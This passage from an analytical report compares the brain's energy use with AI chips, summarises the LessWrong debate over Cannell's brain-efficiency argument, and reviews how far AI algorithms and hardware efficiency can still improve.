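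Sharma uses 10^15 to 10^17, with 10^16 as the central value. Counting only the spikes that cross synapses gives the low end. The estimate rises by orders of magnitude if it also includes processing in dendrites (the branches on which neurons receive signals) and the slower chemical signals that adjust whole groups of neurons.

| Basis of the estimate | Operations per second | Energy per operation at 20 W | Rubin's FP8 energy as a multiple |
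|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's low end | 10^13 | 2,000 fJ | 0.05 |
| Firings, 10^14 synapses | 7 x 10^13 | 286 fJ | 0.4 |
| Firings, 10^15 synapses | 7 x 10^14 | 29 fJ | 3.6 |
| Carlsmith's middle figure | 10^15 | 20 fJ | 5 |
| Sharma's central value | 10^16 | 2 fJ | 50 |
| High end for both | 10^17 | 0.2 fJ | 500 |

By Carlsmith's estimate, Rubin is somewhere between 20 times more efficient than the brain and 500 times less efficient. But he was estimating how much computing would be enough to do the brain's work, and he warns that his figure is neither a minimum nor a unique "equivalent" of the brain. Dividing it by the brain's 20 watts gives the efficiency a computer would need to do this work on the same power, if it needed that many operations.

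The number of operations also depends on the method of simulation. A chip that updated 10^15 synapses every hundredth of a second would do 10^17 operations a second. At 0.7 spikes a second, fewer than 1% of those synapses would receive a spike in each interval. The brain does little work for silent synapses, but a chip that does all the multiplications has a higher operation count because it includes those that change nothing.

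Better counts of synapses and spikes throughout the brain would remove most of the uncertainty about the energy per firing. To find out how many chip operations are equivalent to one firing, researchers would have to replace a well-understood circuit with simpler and simpler models until the replacement stopped working properly.

### How the brain divides its energy

In most biological energy budgets, synapses use more energy than spikes, according to *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*. A signal at a synapse lets charged atoms, or ions, flow into the receiving neuron, which then has to pump them out. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency* cites an analysis in which this pumping accounts for most of the energy used at synapses.

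In *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, Levy and Calvert instead divide the energy into computation and communication. They estimate that computation in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, uses 0.1 watts from ATP, the molecule cells use as fuel. Long-distance communication uses 3.5 watts, 35 times as much. If the 0.1 watts are spread over 10^14 to 10^15 synapses that each fire 0.7 times a second, computation takes 0.14 to 1.4 femtojoules per firing, or roughly 30,000 to 300,000 kT.

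They also find that neurons compute about 10^8 times less efficiently than an ideal device would. However, perfecting the computation would save less than 3% of the 3.6 watts. Using much less energy than the brain therefore depends mainly on reducing the energy spent on communication.

Communication is also the main energy cost in AI chips, according to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, but the brain avoids most memory fetches because a synapse both stores its weight and applies it.

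Much of the brain's energy use also continues whatever the person is doing. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) describes a review by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues, which found that demanding mental tasks use only about 5% more energy than rest. Solving a problem therefore adds about one watt to the brain's 20. But a brain can't shut down between problems, so the full 20 watts is the better figure to compare with the power use of a whole data centre, which also includes idle machines.

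### Cannell's argument that the brain is near the limit

*Brain Efficiency*, a 2022 LessWrong post by Jacob Cannell, makes the most detailed case that the brain is close to physical limits. Cannell wanted to know how much hardware could still improve once machines matched the brain. AI could keep gaining from better hardware long after it reached human level if the brain were a million times less efficient than physics allows, but most of those gains will come before that point if the brain is already close to the limit.

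Cannell's argument covers only machines that, like brains and present chips, lose their signal energy. He puts the energy of a reliable bit at about one electronvolt, or 40 kT, and that of a noisy bit at a tenth of that. He then treats a wire as a row of sections, each about a nanometre long, that each lose the bit's energy as they pass it along. That gives about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre for reliable signals and 10 for noisy ones, close to what wires on real chips use.

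The brain has about a billion metres of wiring by his estimate, and the average fibre carries about 10 bits a second. At 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, sending these signals takes about one watt.

He assumes that the most precise synapses work at about 8 bits. A synapse represents a value by the number of ions that cross it, and that number fluctuates randomly by about its square root. To distinguish 256 (2^8) levels, it therefore needs roughly 256², or 65,000, ions, which he rounds to 100,000. At 0.1 electronvolts per ion, one firing takes 1.6 femtojoules, so 10^14 to 10^15 operations a second take 0.16 to 1.6 watts.

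The wires and synapses together would need between one and three watts. Cannell estimates that the brain actually uses 10 watts, so he concludes that its power use is within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size.

Cannell explains the brain's low speed in the same way. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, roughly a million times slower than a chip's clock. A brain-like machine that ran a thousand times faster would use about 10 kilowatts. At a fixed power, a designer has to choose between a small, fast memory and a huge, slow one, and he thinks a learning machine needs the huge one.

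He says a GPU from 2021 could do enough operations to run a brain-sized network but had less than a thousandth of the necessary memory. About a thousand GPUs could hold the network and run a thousand copies of it at once. Each copy would use a kilowatt or less, up to a hundred times as much as a brain.

### Whether a wire has a minimum energy

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's 2023 post *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* drew more than a hundred comments. The most important dispute was over whether sending a signal along a wire requires a minimum energy per millimetre, because much of Cannell's proposed limit depends on it.

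Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, rejects that minimum in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*. He points out that all the data stored on Earth travel around the Sun using almost no energy, so moving a bit has no minimum energy that grows with distance. He also considers a wire 100 micrometres long. If the voltage at one end rises over a tenth of a nanosecond, it rises along the whole wire at practically the same time. The wire therefore doesn't copy a bit from one section to the next, and its sections never hold different values that have to merge, so the Landauer bound doesn't apply to each section.

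Byrnes blames the losses on transistors, which need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably. The wire itself only needs a signal well above its thermal noise, which he puts at

V = 20 x √(kT x f x Z)

where f is the range of frequencies the signal uses and Z is the wire's impedance, the ratio of voltage to current in a travelling signal. With 3 gigahertz and 100 ohms, the result is 0.7 millivolts. Charging energy grows with the square of the voltage, so present wires use about 500,000 times more energy than the signal requires.

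Another participant, spxtr, calculated the energy loss in a real cable, and Gietelink Oldenziel reproduces the calculation in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*. A hundred metres of rigid coaxial cable turns about nine tenths of a one-watt signal into heat. According to information theory, the cable could carry up to 160 billion bits a second. At that rate, the loss is about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, 200 times lower than even Cannell's figure for noisy wires.

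Cannell had already made an exception for such cases. His summary for the contest says that low-loss connections exist but are much larger or slower, which is why neither brains nor chips use them. The cable is far too thick for a chip. In the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, he also conceded that a wire's sections could be longer than a nanometre, but thought this would require higher voltages.

He also argued that his model could hardly be wrong, because it gives the right capacitance for a wire. The model gives one electron's charge per volt for every 1.23 nanometres, or 1.3 x 10^-10 farads per metre, and a commenter had estimated the same value from a cable's dimensions. Byrnes thinks the agreement is a coincidence, though not a very surprising one. Standard formulas give much the same energy without dividing the wire into nanometre sections. If a wire with 2 x 10^-10 farads per metre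 charges on one bit in four, it uses about 12 femtojoules per bit per millimetre at 0.5 volts, or 50 at 1 volt.

The two models differ at other voltages. At 0.1 volts, Cannell's sections are about three times as long, because slower electrons have longer wavelengths. His rule would then predict about three times as much capacitance, but a metal wire's capacitance doesn't depend on its voltage, so Byrnes is right about the physics.

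However, nobody can yet build chips that exploit it. Byrnes lists several ways to work with millivolt signals, including tiny voltage converters beside each transistor and mechanical switches that carry many electron charges. Some have worked in the laboratory, but he doesn't expect them to reach commercial chips soon. A chip that ran reliably on such signals would settle the dispute in practice.

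Gietelink Oldenziel, who described himself as a layman, awarded prizes to Byrnes, spxtr, Ege Erdil and DaemonicSigil. Gietelink Oldenziel had given a talk supporting Cannell's view, but he became much more sceptical and now thinks the model of wires as rows of tiny sections "seems likely invalid". He still finds many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

### Ions, reliability and heat

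One commenter asked how the brain could be near any limit when a single synaptic event involves about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules and thousands of ions, all of which the cells have to pump back. Cannell replied that besides passing on a bit, a synapse stores a weight, multiplies by it and adjusts it during learning, and that a noisy analog device needs many particles to do that precisely. The commenter answered that this didn't explain why so many particles were necessary.

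The answer depends on how precise synapses are. The measurements Cannell cites put the average at about 5 bits. By his square-root rule, that takes about a thousand ions, 1/64 as many as 8 bits would take. He argues that the few very precise synapses use most of the energy, so the average energy falls by much less than a factor of 64. To show who is right, researchers would need to measure how precisely individual synapses transmit signals, not just how finely their sizes vary.

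A digital circuit can also avoid the square-root rule. An 8-bit multiplier that erases 320 bits at 63 kT each uses about 20,000 kT, while 100,000 ions use almost 400,000 kT at 0.1 electronvolts each. The digital figure leaves out the energy used by the wires, which Cannell estimates would cancel the advantage at around 8 bits.

DaemonicSigil's entry, *Time and energy costs to erase a bit*, calculated how close the energy needed to erase a bit could get to the Landauer bound. Cannell objected that DaemonicSigil had confused the average energy of many erasures with the energy needed to erase one particular bit reliably. His objection is too strong, because Jun and colleagues' bead experiment lost far less energy per erasure than the height of the energy barrier between the bit's two states. However, nobody has built a whole processor that works this way.

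Cannell's argument about heat is weaker. He spreads the brain's 10 watts over a surface of 0.01 square metres, which gives 1,000 watts per square metre, about as intense as sunlight on the ground. From this he calculates how hot a smaller brain would get if it lost heat only by radiation. But a one-litre sphere, roughly the size he gives for the brain, has a surface of about 0.048 square metres, so 10 watts comes to only about 200 watts per square metre. Commenters also pointed out that neither brains nor chips rely on radiation, and that a liquid can carry heat from a small machine to a large radiator. Heat limits how small the human brain can be inside a human body, but that is much weaker evidence of a limit on a machine with its own cooling system.

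### What an operation is worth

Energy per operation doesn't measure how much each operation achieves. One commenter objected that Cannell's comparison of the brain with AI doesn't rule out that both brains and neural networks waste most of their operations. Cannell thought this unlikely because evolution and engineers had reached similar designs independently. But the brain's slow neurons may have ruled out some good methods. The brain recognises an image in perhaps a dozen to a hundred sequential steps, so evolution could hardly have found a method that needs a thousand, even if that method used far fewer operations overall.

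Another comment, on the contest results, noted that Carlsmith was careful to estimate only the computing needed to model the brain. Comparing the "amount of computation" that brains and chips perform requires the further assumption that their operations are equally useful.

Comparing the energy needed for finished work avoids this assumption. Olin-Ammentorp assumes that people speak about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses 6 joules per word. Counting two tokens per word, he finds that 12 language models running on Nvidia's H100 and B200 used clearly less energy per word. By the same conversion, Qwen 3 32B uses 0.3 joules per word in ordinary chat, a twentieth of the brain's figure. With reasoning, it used 2,192 joules on a hard science question, as much as a brain uses in about 110 seconds.

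These figures depend on batching. The brain serves one person and keeps all its knowledge available at once. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that knowledge at 59 to 590 terabytes, while the largest accelerator in his survey holds 288 gigabytes. A model with a terabyte of parameters, serving one user at a time on A100 chips, would use about 106 joules per token, or 212 per word. That is 35 times as much as the brain uses per word.

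The brain also learns as it works. Olin-Ammentorp calculates that a human body running at 100 watts uses about as much energy in 25 years as it takes to train a model with 10 billion parameters. That is 22 megawatt-hours. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 1,300 times as much, but many users can share the trained model.

A machine also doesn't have to match the brain's efficiency to be worth running. Byrnes notes that an AI as capable as a person that used a thousand times as much power as the brain would still cost less in electricity than his local minimum wage. Cannell replied that efficiency matters for robots, and that at 20 kilowatts each, the world's entire power supply could run only about 250 million such machines.

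To compare the usefulness of operations, researchers would need to give people and AI systems the same tasks, require the same quality and count all the energy used, including during idle time and a share of training. The smallest model that matched people on a broad set of tasks would show how many operations are enough. If it needed far fewer than 10^15 operations a second, much of the computing these estimates attribute to the brain would be unnecessary for those tasks.

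## What is known about how far algorithms can improve

Two programs that do the same calculation on the same computer can differ in speed by a factor of tens of thousands. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) showed this in *There's plenty of room at the Top* by multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers), each with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. They first wrote the program in Python, which is easy to use but slow to run, and then rewrote it six times for the same computer, which had 18 processor cores.

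| Version | Running time | Gain over the previous version | Share of the machine's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 25,552 s | | under 0.001% |
| Java | 2,373 s | 10.8 | 0.01% |
| C | 543 s | 4.4 | 0.03% |
| Work divided among the cores | 69.8 s | 7.8 | 0.24% |
| Matrices divided into small blocks | 3.80 s | 18.4 | 4.3% |
| Vector instructions, chosen automatically | 1.10 s | 3.5 | 15% |
| Vector instructions, chosen by hand | 0.41 s | 2.7 | 40% |

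Python is slow because the computer has to interpret each instruction every time it runs. Dividing the matrices into blocks gave the largest speedup, since a small block fits in the cache and the program can use it many times before going back to main memory. Vector instructions apply one operation to several numbers at once.

The last version was about 63,000 times as fast as the first, but all seven did the same 1.4 x 10^11 multiplications and additions, so algorithmic efficiency, in the sense of operations needed for a result, did not change. The whole gain came from using more of the machine's peak speed. Because the last version already reached 40% of that peak, further rewriting could gain at most another factor of 2.5. In a teaching version of the exercise, Intel's library for matrix arithmetic was no faster than the best handwritten program.

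AI developers have little of this left to gain. Most of a language model's operations are for matrix multiplication, and developers run these with libraries that programmers have tuned in this way, so training runs already reach tens of percent of a chip's peak speed.

### What mathematics can prove

Going beyond that requires a method with fewer operations. For a few problems, mathematicians know how few are possible. A list of n different items can start in n! orders (n x (n-1) x ... x 1), and a sorting program has to find out which one it has. Each comparison of two items has two possible results, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. Sorting therefore takes at least

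k ≥ log₂(n!)

comparisons in the worst case. For a million items the minimum is 18.49 million. Merge sort, a method from the 1940s, needs at most 18.95 million, only 2.5% more, so no future discovery can make sorting by comparison much cheaper. The proof doesn't cover programs that sort whole numbers by their digits, because they never compare two items. Even a proved minimum holds only for the operations that the proof allows.

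Matrix multiplication is much less settled. The school method uses n³ multiplications to multiply two n x n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 x 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying this method repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices makes the total grow as n^2.81. By 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.3713, but the methods behind that record save work only on matrices too large for any computer to hold. The known lower bound was only proportional to n², because a program has to read every number at least once.

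For a matrix with 16,384 rows and columns, a common size in Llama 3.1 405B, the school method does about 16,000 times as much work as that lower bound. Five rounds of Strassen's method would save about half of the multiplications, but would also add memory traffic and increase rounding errors, so AI libraries rarely use the method.

Some AI work could not benefit even from a perfect algorithm for multiplying matrices. When a model generates text for a single user, it multiplies each matrix by one column of numbers, which takes only two operations for every number it reads.

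### The spanning-tree result of November 2026

The minimum spanning tree problem asks for the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. A telephone company might want to join n towns using some of m possible cables, for example. The problem is a good test of how close algorithms can get to a proved minimum, because people have worked on it for a century and a result in November 2026 nearly closed it. Bosagh Zadeh (2026), in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*, lists how many comparisons of link costs each method needs, including these:

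| Year | Method | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1926 | Borůvka | up to about 2m x log₂ n |
| 1975–76 | Yao; Cheriton and Tarjan | proportional to m log log n |
| 1995 | Karger, Klein and Tarjan, using random choices | proportional to m on average |
| 2000 | Chazelle | proportional to m x α(m,n) |
| 2026 | Khanna, Putterman and Song | proportional to m |
| 2026 | Eriksson | at most 944m |
| 2026 | Bosagh Zadeh | under 5.824m |

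Chazelle's bound includes a factor α, the inverse Ackermann function, which grows so slowly that it is at most 4 for any network a computer could store. Khanna, Putterman and Song removed this factor by proving that a method without random choices can find the tree in time proportional to the number of links. They say AI generated the main ideas.

The 2026 proof changes less in practice than it might seem, because it implies that an existing method already ran in linear time. Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published that method in 2002, and it was as fast as any deterministic method could be, apart from a constant factor. Its exact running time was unknown, and *Linear-Time Pointer-Machine Algorithms for Path-Evaluation Problems on Trees and Graphs* lists it as an open problem.

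The constant factor was large at first, at 944 comparisons per link, but Bosagh Zadeh had reduced it to 5.824 by the end of the month. Even that doesn't always beat older methods. For 10^8 points, a 2012 version of a classic method needs at most 6.7 comparisons per link with 10^9 links, and at most 3.4 with ten times as many. The new count also includes only comparisons, leaving out other work such as some exhaustive searches.

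Bosagh Zadeh also raised the lower bound, from half a comparison per link to 1.641. The argument starts with six towns and all 15 possible links between them. The towns can be divided into two groups of three in ten ways. Suppose the links inside one group are the cheapest, those inside the other come next, and the nine between the groups cost the most. The program then has to find the most expensive link inside each group, which takes two comparisons per group, and the cheapest of the nine links between the groups, which takes eight.

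Each of these 12 comparisons can go either way, so every division of the towns leads to at least 2^12, or 4,096, different sequences of results. No two divisions can share a sequence, because the division can be read from the finished tree. The program must therefore allow for at least 40,960 sequences across the 10 divisions. Fifteen comparisons allow only 2^15, or 32,768, so for some costs the program needs a sixteenth comparison, one more than the number of links.

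The best proved method for finding the minimum spanning tree of a large network now needs less than 3.55 times the proved minimum number of comparisons. Nobody can put a similar bound on the gap for training a language model. Although the spanning tree problem is exactly defined, it took until 2026 to prove that some large networks need substantially more than one comparison per link.

### How researchers measure progress in AI

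Without a proved minimum, researchers measure how fast the computation needed for a given ability is falling. Companies rarely train a new model just to match an old one, so outsiders have to infer the gain from models that differ in size, date and the tests they took. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They gave each model an ability A, and each test a difficulty D and a slope s, and assumed that

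score = 1 / (1 + e^(-s(A - D)))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting all the scores together puts models on one scale even if they never took the same test. GPT-4 is at 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 is at 2.65, and the best models gained about 0.55 a year.

The next step separates the effect of more computation from that of better methods:

A = k x ln F + b

Here F is the training computation in FLOP, k is how much extra computation helps, and b is the quality of the method. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Llama models, because within each family Meta used the same method at several sizes. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed ability fell each year by a factor of

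e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The uncertainty is very large because k sits inside the exponent, where small changes have big effects.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly fall in computation needed | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

The full range therefore runs from no progress to a fiftyfold improvement a year. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to leave it out.

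Kaplan's disclosures about Anthropic suggest a rate above sixfold a year, because some of the 2026 Claude models that advanced the frontier took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 x 10^25, so the computation used to train a leading model need not have grown more than fivefold in a little over three years. If ability kept rising by 0.55 a year, it rose by about 1.8 in total. With k at 0.168, five times the computation explains a rise of only 0.27. Better methods would have to explain the rest, by improving about 16-fold a year.

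Part of that gain comes from moving computation from training to answering, because reasoning models use more computation per answer. One estimate is that the switch to reasoning gave a tenfold gain in training efficiency. Without the switch, the rate falls from 16-fold to about 8-fold a year, which is close to the sixfold estimate given the uncertainty in k.

### What training loss leaves out

Pretraining loss is a narrower measure than test scores, which reflect everything a company does to a model. It is a model's average error in predicting the next token, measured after the first stage of training and before any reinforcement learning. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues for using it to compare developers and gives the figures for the models OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and the test text comes from the company's own code.

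overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was as unsure of the next token as someone choosing among e^0.99, or 2.7, equally likely options. At 0.76 the number of options is 2.1.

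Loss doesn't determine ability, however. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on Kaplan's reply to Pachocki, gives both measures for several OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores lower on the index. The reasoning models o1 and o3 owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning, whose effects pretraining loss can't measure. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, o3 scores 0.74 higher than GPT-4o, a gain equal to that from 80 times more training computation at the average k. Nearly all of this gain would be missing from the loss.

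### Gains that grow with the size of the training run

Researchers usually measure progress by assuming that a better method saves the same share of computation in small and large training runs. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test this assumption. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested it in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) and found that the most important gains depend heavily on scale.

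*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), also led by Ho, estimated that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To explain this estimate, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer and undid its innovations one at a time, such as the way it encodes word order and the procedure that adjusts its parameters. Most of these innovations improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. They also compared the transformer with an LSTM, the leading design for language before the transformer, which reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary.

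Together, the changes improved efficiency 7.9-fold over the LSTM, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying their separate gains. Adding other researchers' estimates for mixtures of experts, better training text and better ways of splitting text into tokens raises the total to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

The explanation lies in how error falls as training runs grow. Suppose the avoidable error of the old method falls in proportion to C^-a, where C is the computation, and that of the new method falls faster, as C^-b. Matching what the old method does with C then takes the new one an amount proportional to C^(a/b), so the gain grows as

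C^(1 - a/b)

If a is 0.07 and b is 0.10, for example, the gain doubles with every tenfold increase in computation, without anyone inventing anything new.

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a high error and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. But a modern transformer and an early-style one improved at almost the same rate as they grew, so the many smaller innovations since 2017 gave roughly the same efficiency gain across model sizes.

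They then extended the trends to the size of a 2023 training run, 1.3 x 10^22 FLOP:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to transformers | 352 |
| Better balance between parameters and training text | 3.7 |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 |
| All together | about 3,360 |

The first two depend on scale and account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The second is DeepMind's 2022 correction to an earlier rule, under which large models were trained on too little text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post based largely on the same research, suggests that the mistake lasted for years partly because it made little difference until training runs became very large.

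The largest transformer Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would take about 10^17 FLOP to train, so the extrapolation assumes that the trend holds over another five orders of magnitude. They report that the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain if the difference between the exponents is 25% larger or smaller. But researchers have spent far more effort tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM could narrow the gap. The experiments also leave out improvements in training text and all progress since 2023, including reinforcement learning.

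### Why scale matters for extrapolation

Measured efficiency can rise steadily even when researchers have stopped finding better methods. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that keeps using the same mixture-of-experts transformer while its training runs grow 4.1-fold a year, the historical rate for notable models. The transformer's efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but it stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

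Efficiency gains in the thousands-fold went to companies that could afford the largest training runs. For smaller runs of 10^16 FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold, or 35% a year, which is less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would have given over the same period.

Forecasts for a world with limited electricity or chips therefore can't assume that algorithms will keep improving at their historical rate. If training runs stopped growing, the part of progress that comes from scale would stop too. Researchers would also find it harder to discover methods that depend on scale, since a method that helps greatly at 10^26 FLOP might look useless in a small trial. This may be why Kaplan, who credits algorithms with most of the recent gains, still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

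The switch from LSTMs to transformers can't explain the sixfold rate in the same way, though, because the language models that Ho and colleagues studied were already transformers. Progress since 2023 has come either from sources that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, such as training data and reinforcement learning, or from newer changes that also depend on scale. No published experiment distinguishes between these two explanations.

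Davidson gives a made-up example of the second possibility, in which a mixture of experts gives a 10% gain at 10^20 FLOP and a fourfold gain at 10^25. He expects the resulting error in companies' own estimates to be small, but accepts in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that progress might be much slower if training runs could not grow. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, foresaw no bottlenecks when it examined Anthropic's research, and Davidson counts this as evidence against such a slowdown.

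### Two floors, and why neither gives a minimum cost

Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would sometimes be wrong about the next token. This irreducible error is the 1.69 in DeepMind's 2022 formula, or 2.4 bits per token, which is 0.6 bits per character at four characters to a token. The figure is plausible, because the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter in 1951 by having people guess the next letter of English texts.

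But this value depends on the text and how it is divided into tokens. Gundlach and colleagues used 1.9 for different text and tokens, and OpenAI's models already have losses below 0.8 on the company's own code, which is much more predictable than prose.

By DeepMind's formula, a well-balanced model trained with 10^24 FLOP has a loss of 1.92, and one trained with 10^26 FLOP has a loss of 1.80. A hundred times the computation halves the avoidable part of the loss, from 0.23 to 0.11, and halving it again would take roughly another hundredfold increase. Only about 6% of the larger model's loss is avoidable, but small reductions in loss can go with large gains in ability, as OpenAI's mathematical results suggest.

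The irreducible error also limits how well a model can predict, but it doesn't determine how much computation the model needs to reach a given error. The formula's other numbers describe one way of training transformers in 2022. A method whose error falls faster with computation could reach 1.80 with far less than 10^26 FLOP, even if the irreducible error stayed the same.

The second lower limit concerns memory. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on invented biographies, so they knew exactly how much information there was to learn. The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter if they saw each fact a thousand times. Reducing the parameters to 8 bits each did not lower this capacity, but reducing them to 4 bits lowered it to about 0.7 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random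 strings instead and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter. By these estimates, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold between 14 and 25 billion bits.

This sets a minimum size for a model that has to reproduce a given body of facts, at least with present training methods, but not a minimum amount of training computation. In the biography experiments, models trained on each fact only a hundred times stored about 1 bit per parameter. Storing the same facts at that rate takes twice as many parameters but a tenth as many training tokens. Since training computation is proportional to parameters times tokens, the larger model needs a fifth of the computation.

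A model can also look facts up instead of storing them, and nobody knows how many bits it needs to be good at a skill such as proving theorems. Once one model has an ability, anyone with its parameters can copy them without any training. A true minimum would have to include the work of finding those parameters for the first time, which depends on what the searcher already knows. No one has proved a minimum that either contradicts or supports the estimate that software could still become 12 orders of magnitude more efficient.

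### What would show that the gains are running out

The best test of how much algorithms can still improve would be for a company to train models each year with its newest method and the previous year's, using the same number of FLOP, and compare them on the same tests. Davidson asks AI companies to publish data that would allow such comparisons. If the newer method's advantage shrank towards zero over the years at 10^22, 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, current kinds of methods would have little room left to improve. Testing at one size wouldn't be enough, because gains could vanish in small runs but continue in large ones.

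A few years of slow progress on one measure are weak evidence that a limit is near. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line to OpenAI's figures and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. In December 2025, at the end of the slow period, Dettmers wrote that the transformer was close to its physical optimum. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the new figures to confirm that pretraining still has room to improve.

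The acceleration is also weak evidence about algorithms. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and much more computation at once. If so, part of the drop is a one-time recovery. To find out how much, outsiders would need each model's training FLOP as well as its loss.

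Rising effort would be a more worrying sign than slower progress. Davidson describes a ratio that many forecasts use:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If research effort has to grow faster and faster to keep efficiency growing sixfold a year, r is falling and gains are becoming harder to find. AI systems now do a growing share of the research, which adds to research effort but isn't included in a count of staff. Progress could therefore speed up even while r falls.

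METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. This makes it unlikely that progress will stop soon, but doesn't show whether each new gain is getting harder to find. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, because that evidence could help competitors. Loss figures are also limited, because Anthropic and OpenAI each measure theirs on private code. As oaoage notes, outsiders can compare how fast the two companies' losses fall but can't tell which company's models predict better.

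## How fast the gap is closing and what could stop it early

Computers have been getting more energy-efficient for eighty years, but more slowly since about 2000. Katti and colleagues put the energy of one operation at about 100 joules in the 1940s, and it has since fallen by more than 12 orders of magnitude. Jonathan Koomey found that the number of computations per joule at peak output doubled every 1.57 years from the 1950s to 2010, a pattern known as Koomey's law. *Sustainable Computing* (2022) cites a revised estimate of 2.6 years since 2000. The slowdown is partly due to the end of Dennard scaling.

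Supercomputers have improved at the slower pace. *Evolution of computing energy efficiency* (Prieto, Prieto and Escobar, 2024) found that the efficiency of the best machines doubled every 2.29 years between 2008 and 2023. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) reports that record efficiency rose from 4.5 billion operations per joule in late 2013 to 65.39 billion in 2023, doubling about every 2.5 years, with little improvement in the last few rankings it covers.

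Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years for the energy efficiency of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* gives three years for GPUs built for machine learning. The table shows how long it would take at each rate to reach a 100-fold gain and the 200-fold gain that Ho and colleagues think CMOS still allows.

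| Trend | Doubling time | 100-fold gain | 200-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koomey's original law | 1.57 years | 10 years | 12 years |
| Leading AI chips | 2 years | 13 years | 15 years |
| Best supercomputers, 2008–2023 | 2.29 years | 15 years | 18 years |
| Computing since 2000 | 2.6 years | 17 years | 20 years |
| Machine-learning GPUs | 3 years | 20 years | 23 years |

Counting twenty years from the H100's release in 2022, chips would reach the limit in 2042. Rubin is still about 130 times short of the limit at FP16, so if efficiency doubles every 2.6 years, the date is closer to 2044. Progress would probably slow before then, because the last part of the gain needs much lower voltages and much shorter wires than the industry roadmap projects.

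Among the latest chips, the pace of improvement depends heavily on numerical precision. These figures compare the H100 with Rubin, which came out four years later, using dense peak rates and the lower of Rubin's power ratings, 1,800 watts.

| Precision | Gain in operations per joule | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 on both chips | 1.6 | 6 years |
| FP8 on both chips | 3.4 | 2.2 years |
| FP8 on the H100, FP4 on Rubin | 6.9 | 1.4 years |
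| FP16 on the H100, FP4 on Rubin | 14 | 1.1 years |

Energy efficiency has kept improving at the usual rate for companies that work at FP8, but it has almost stopped improving for those that need FP16. At Rubin's higher rating of 2,300 watts, the doubling times lengthen to 13 years for FP16 and 2.8 years for FP8.

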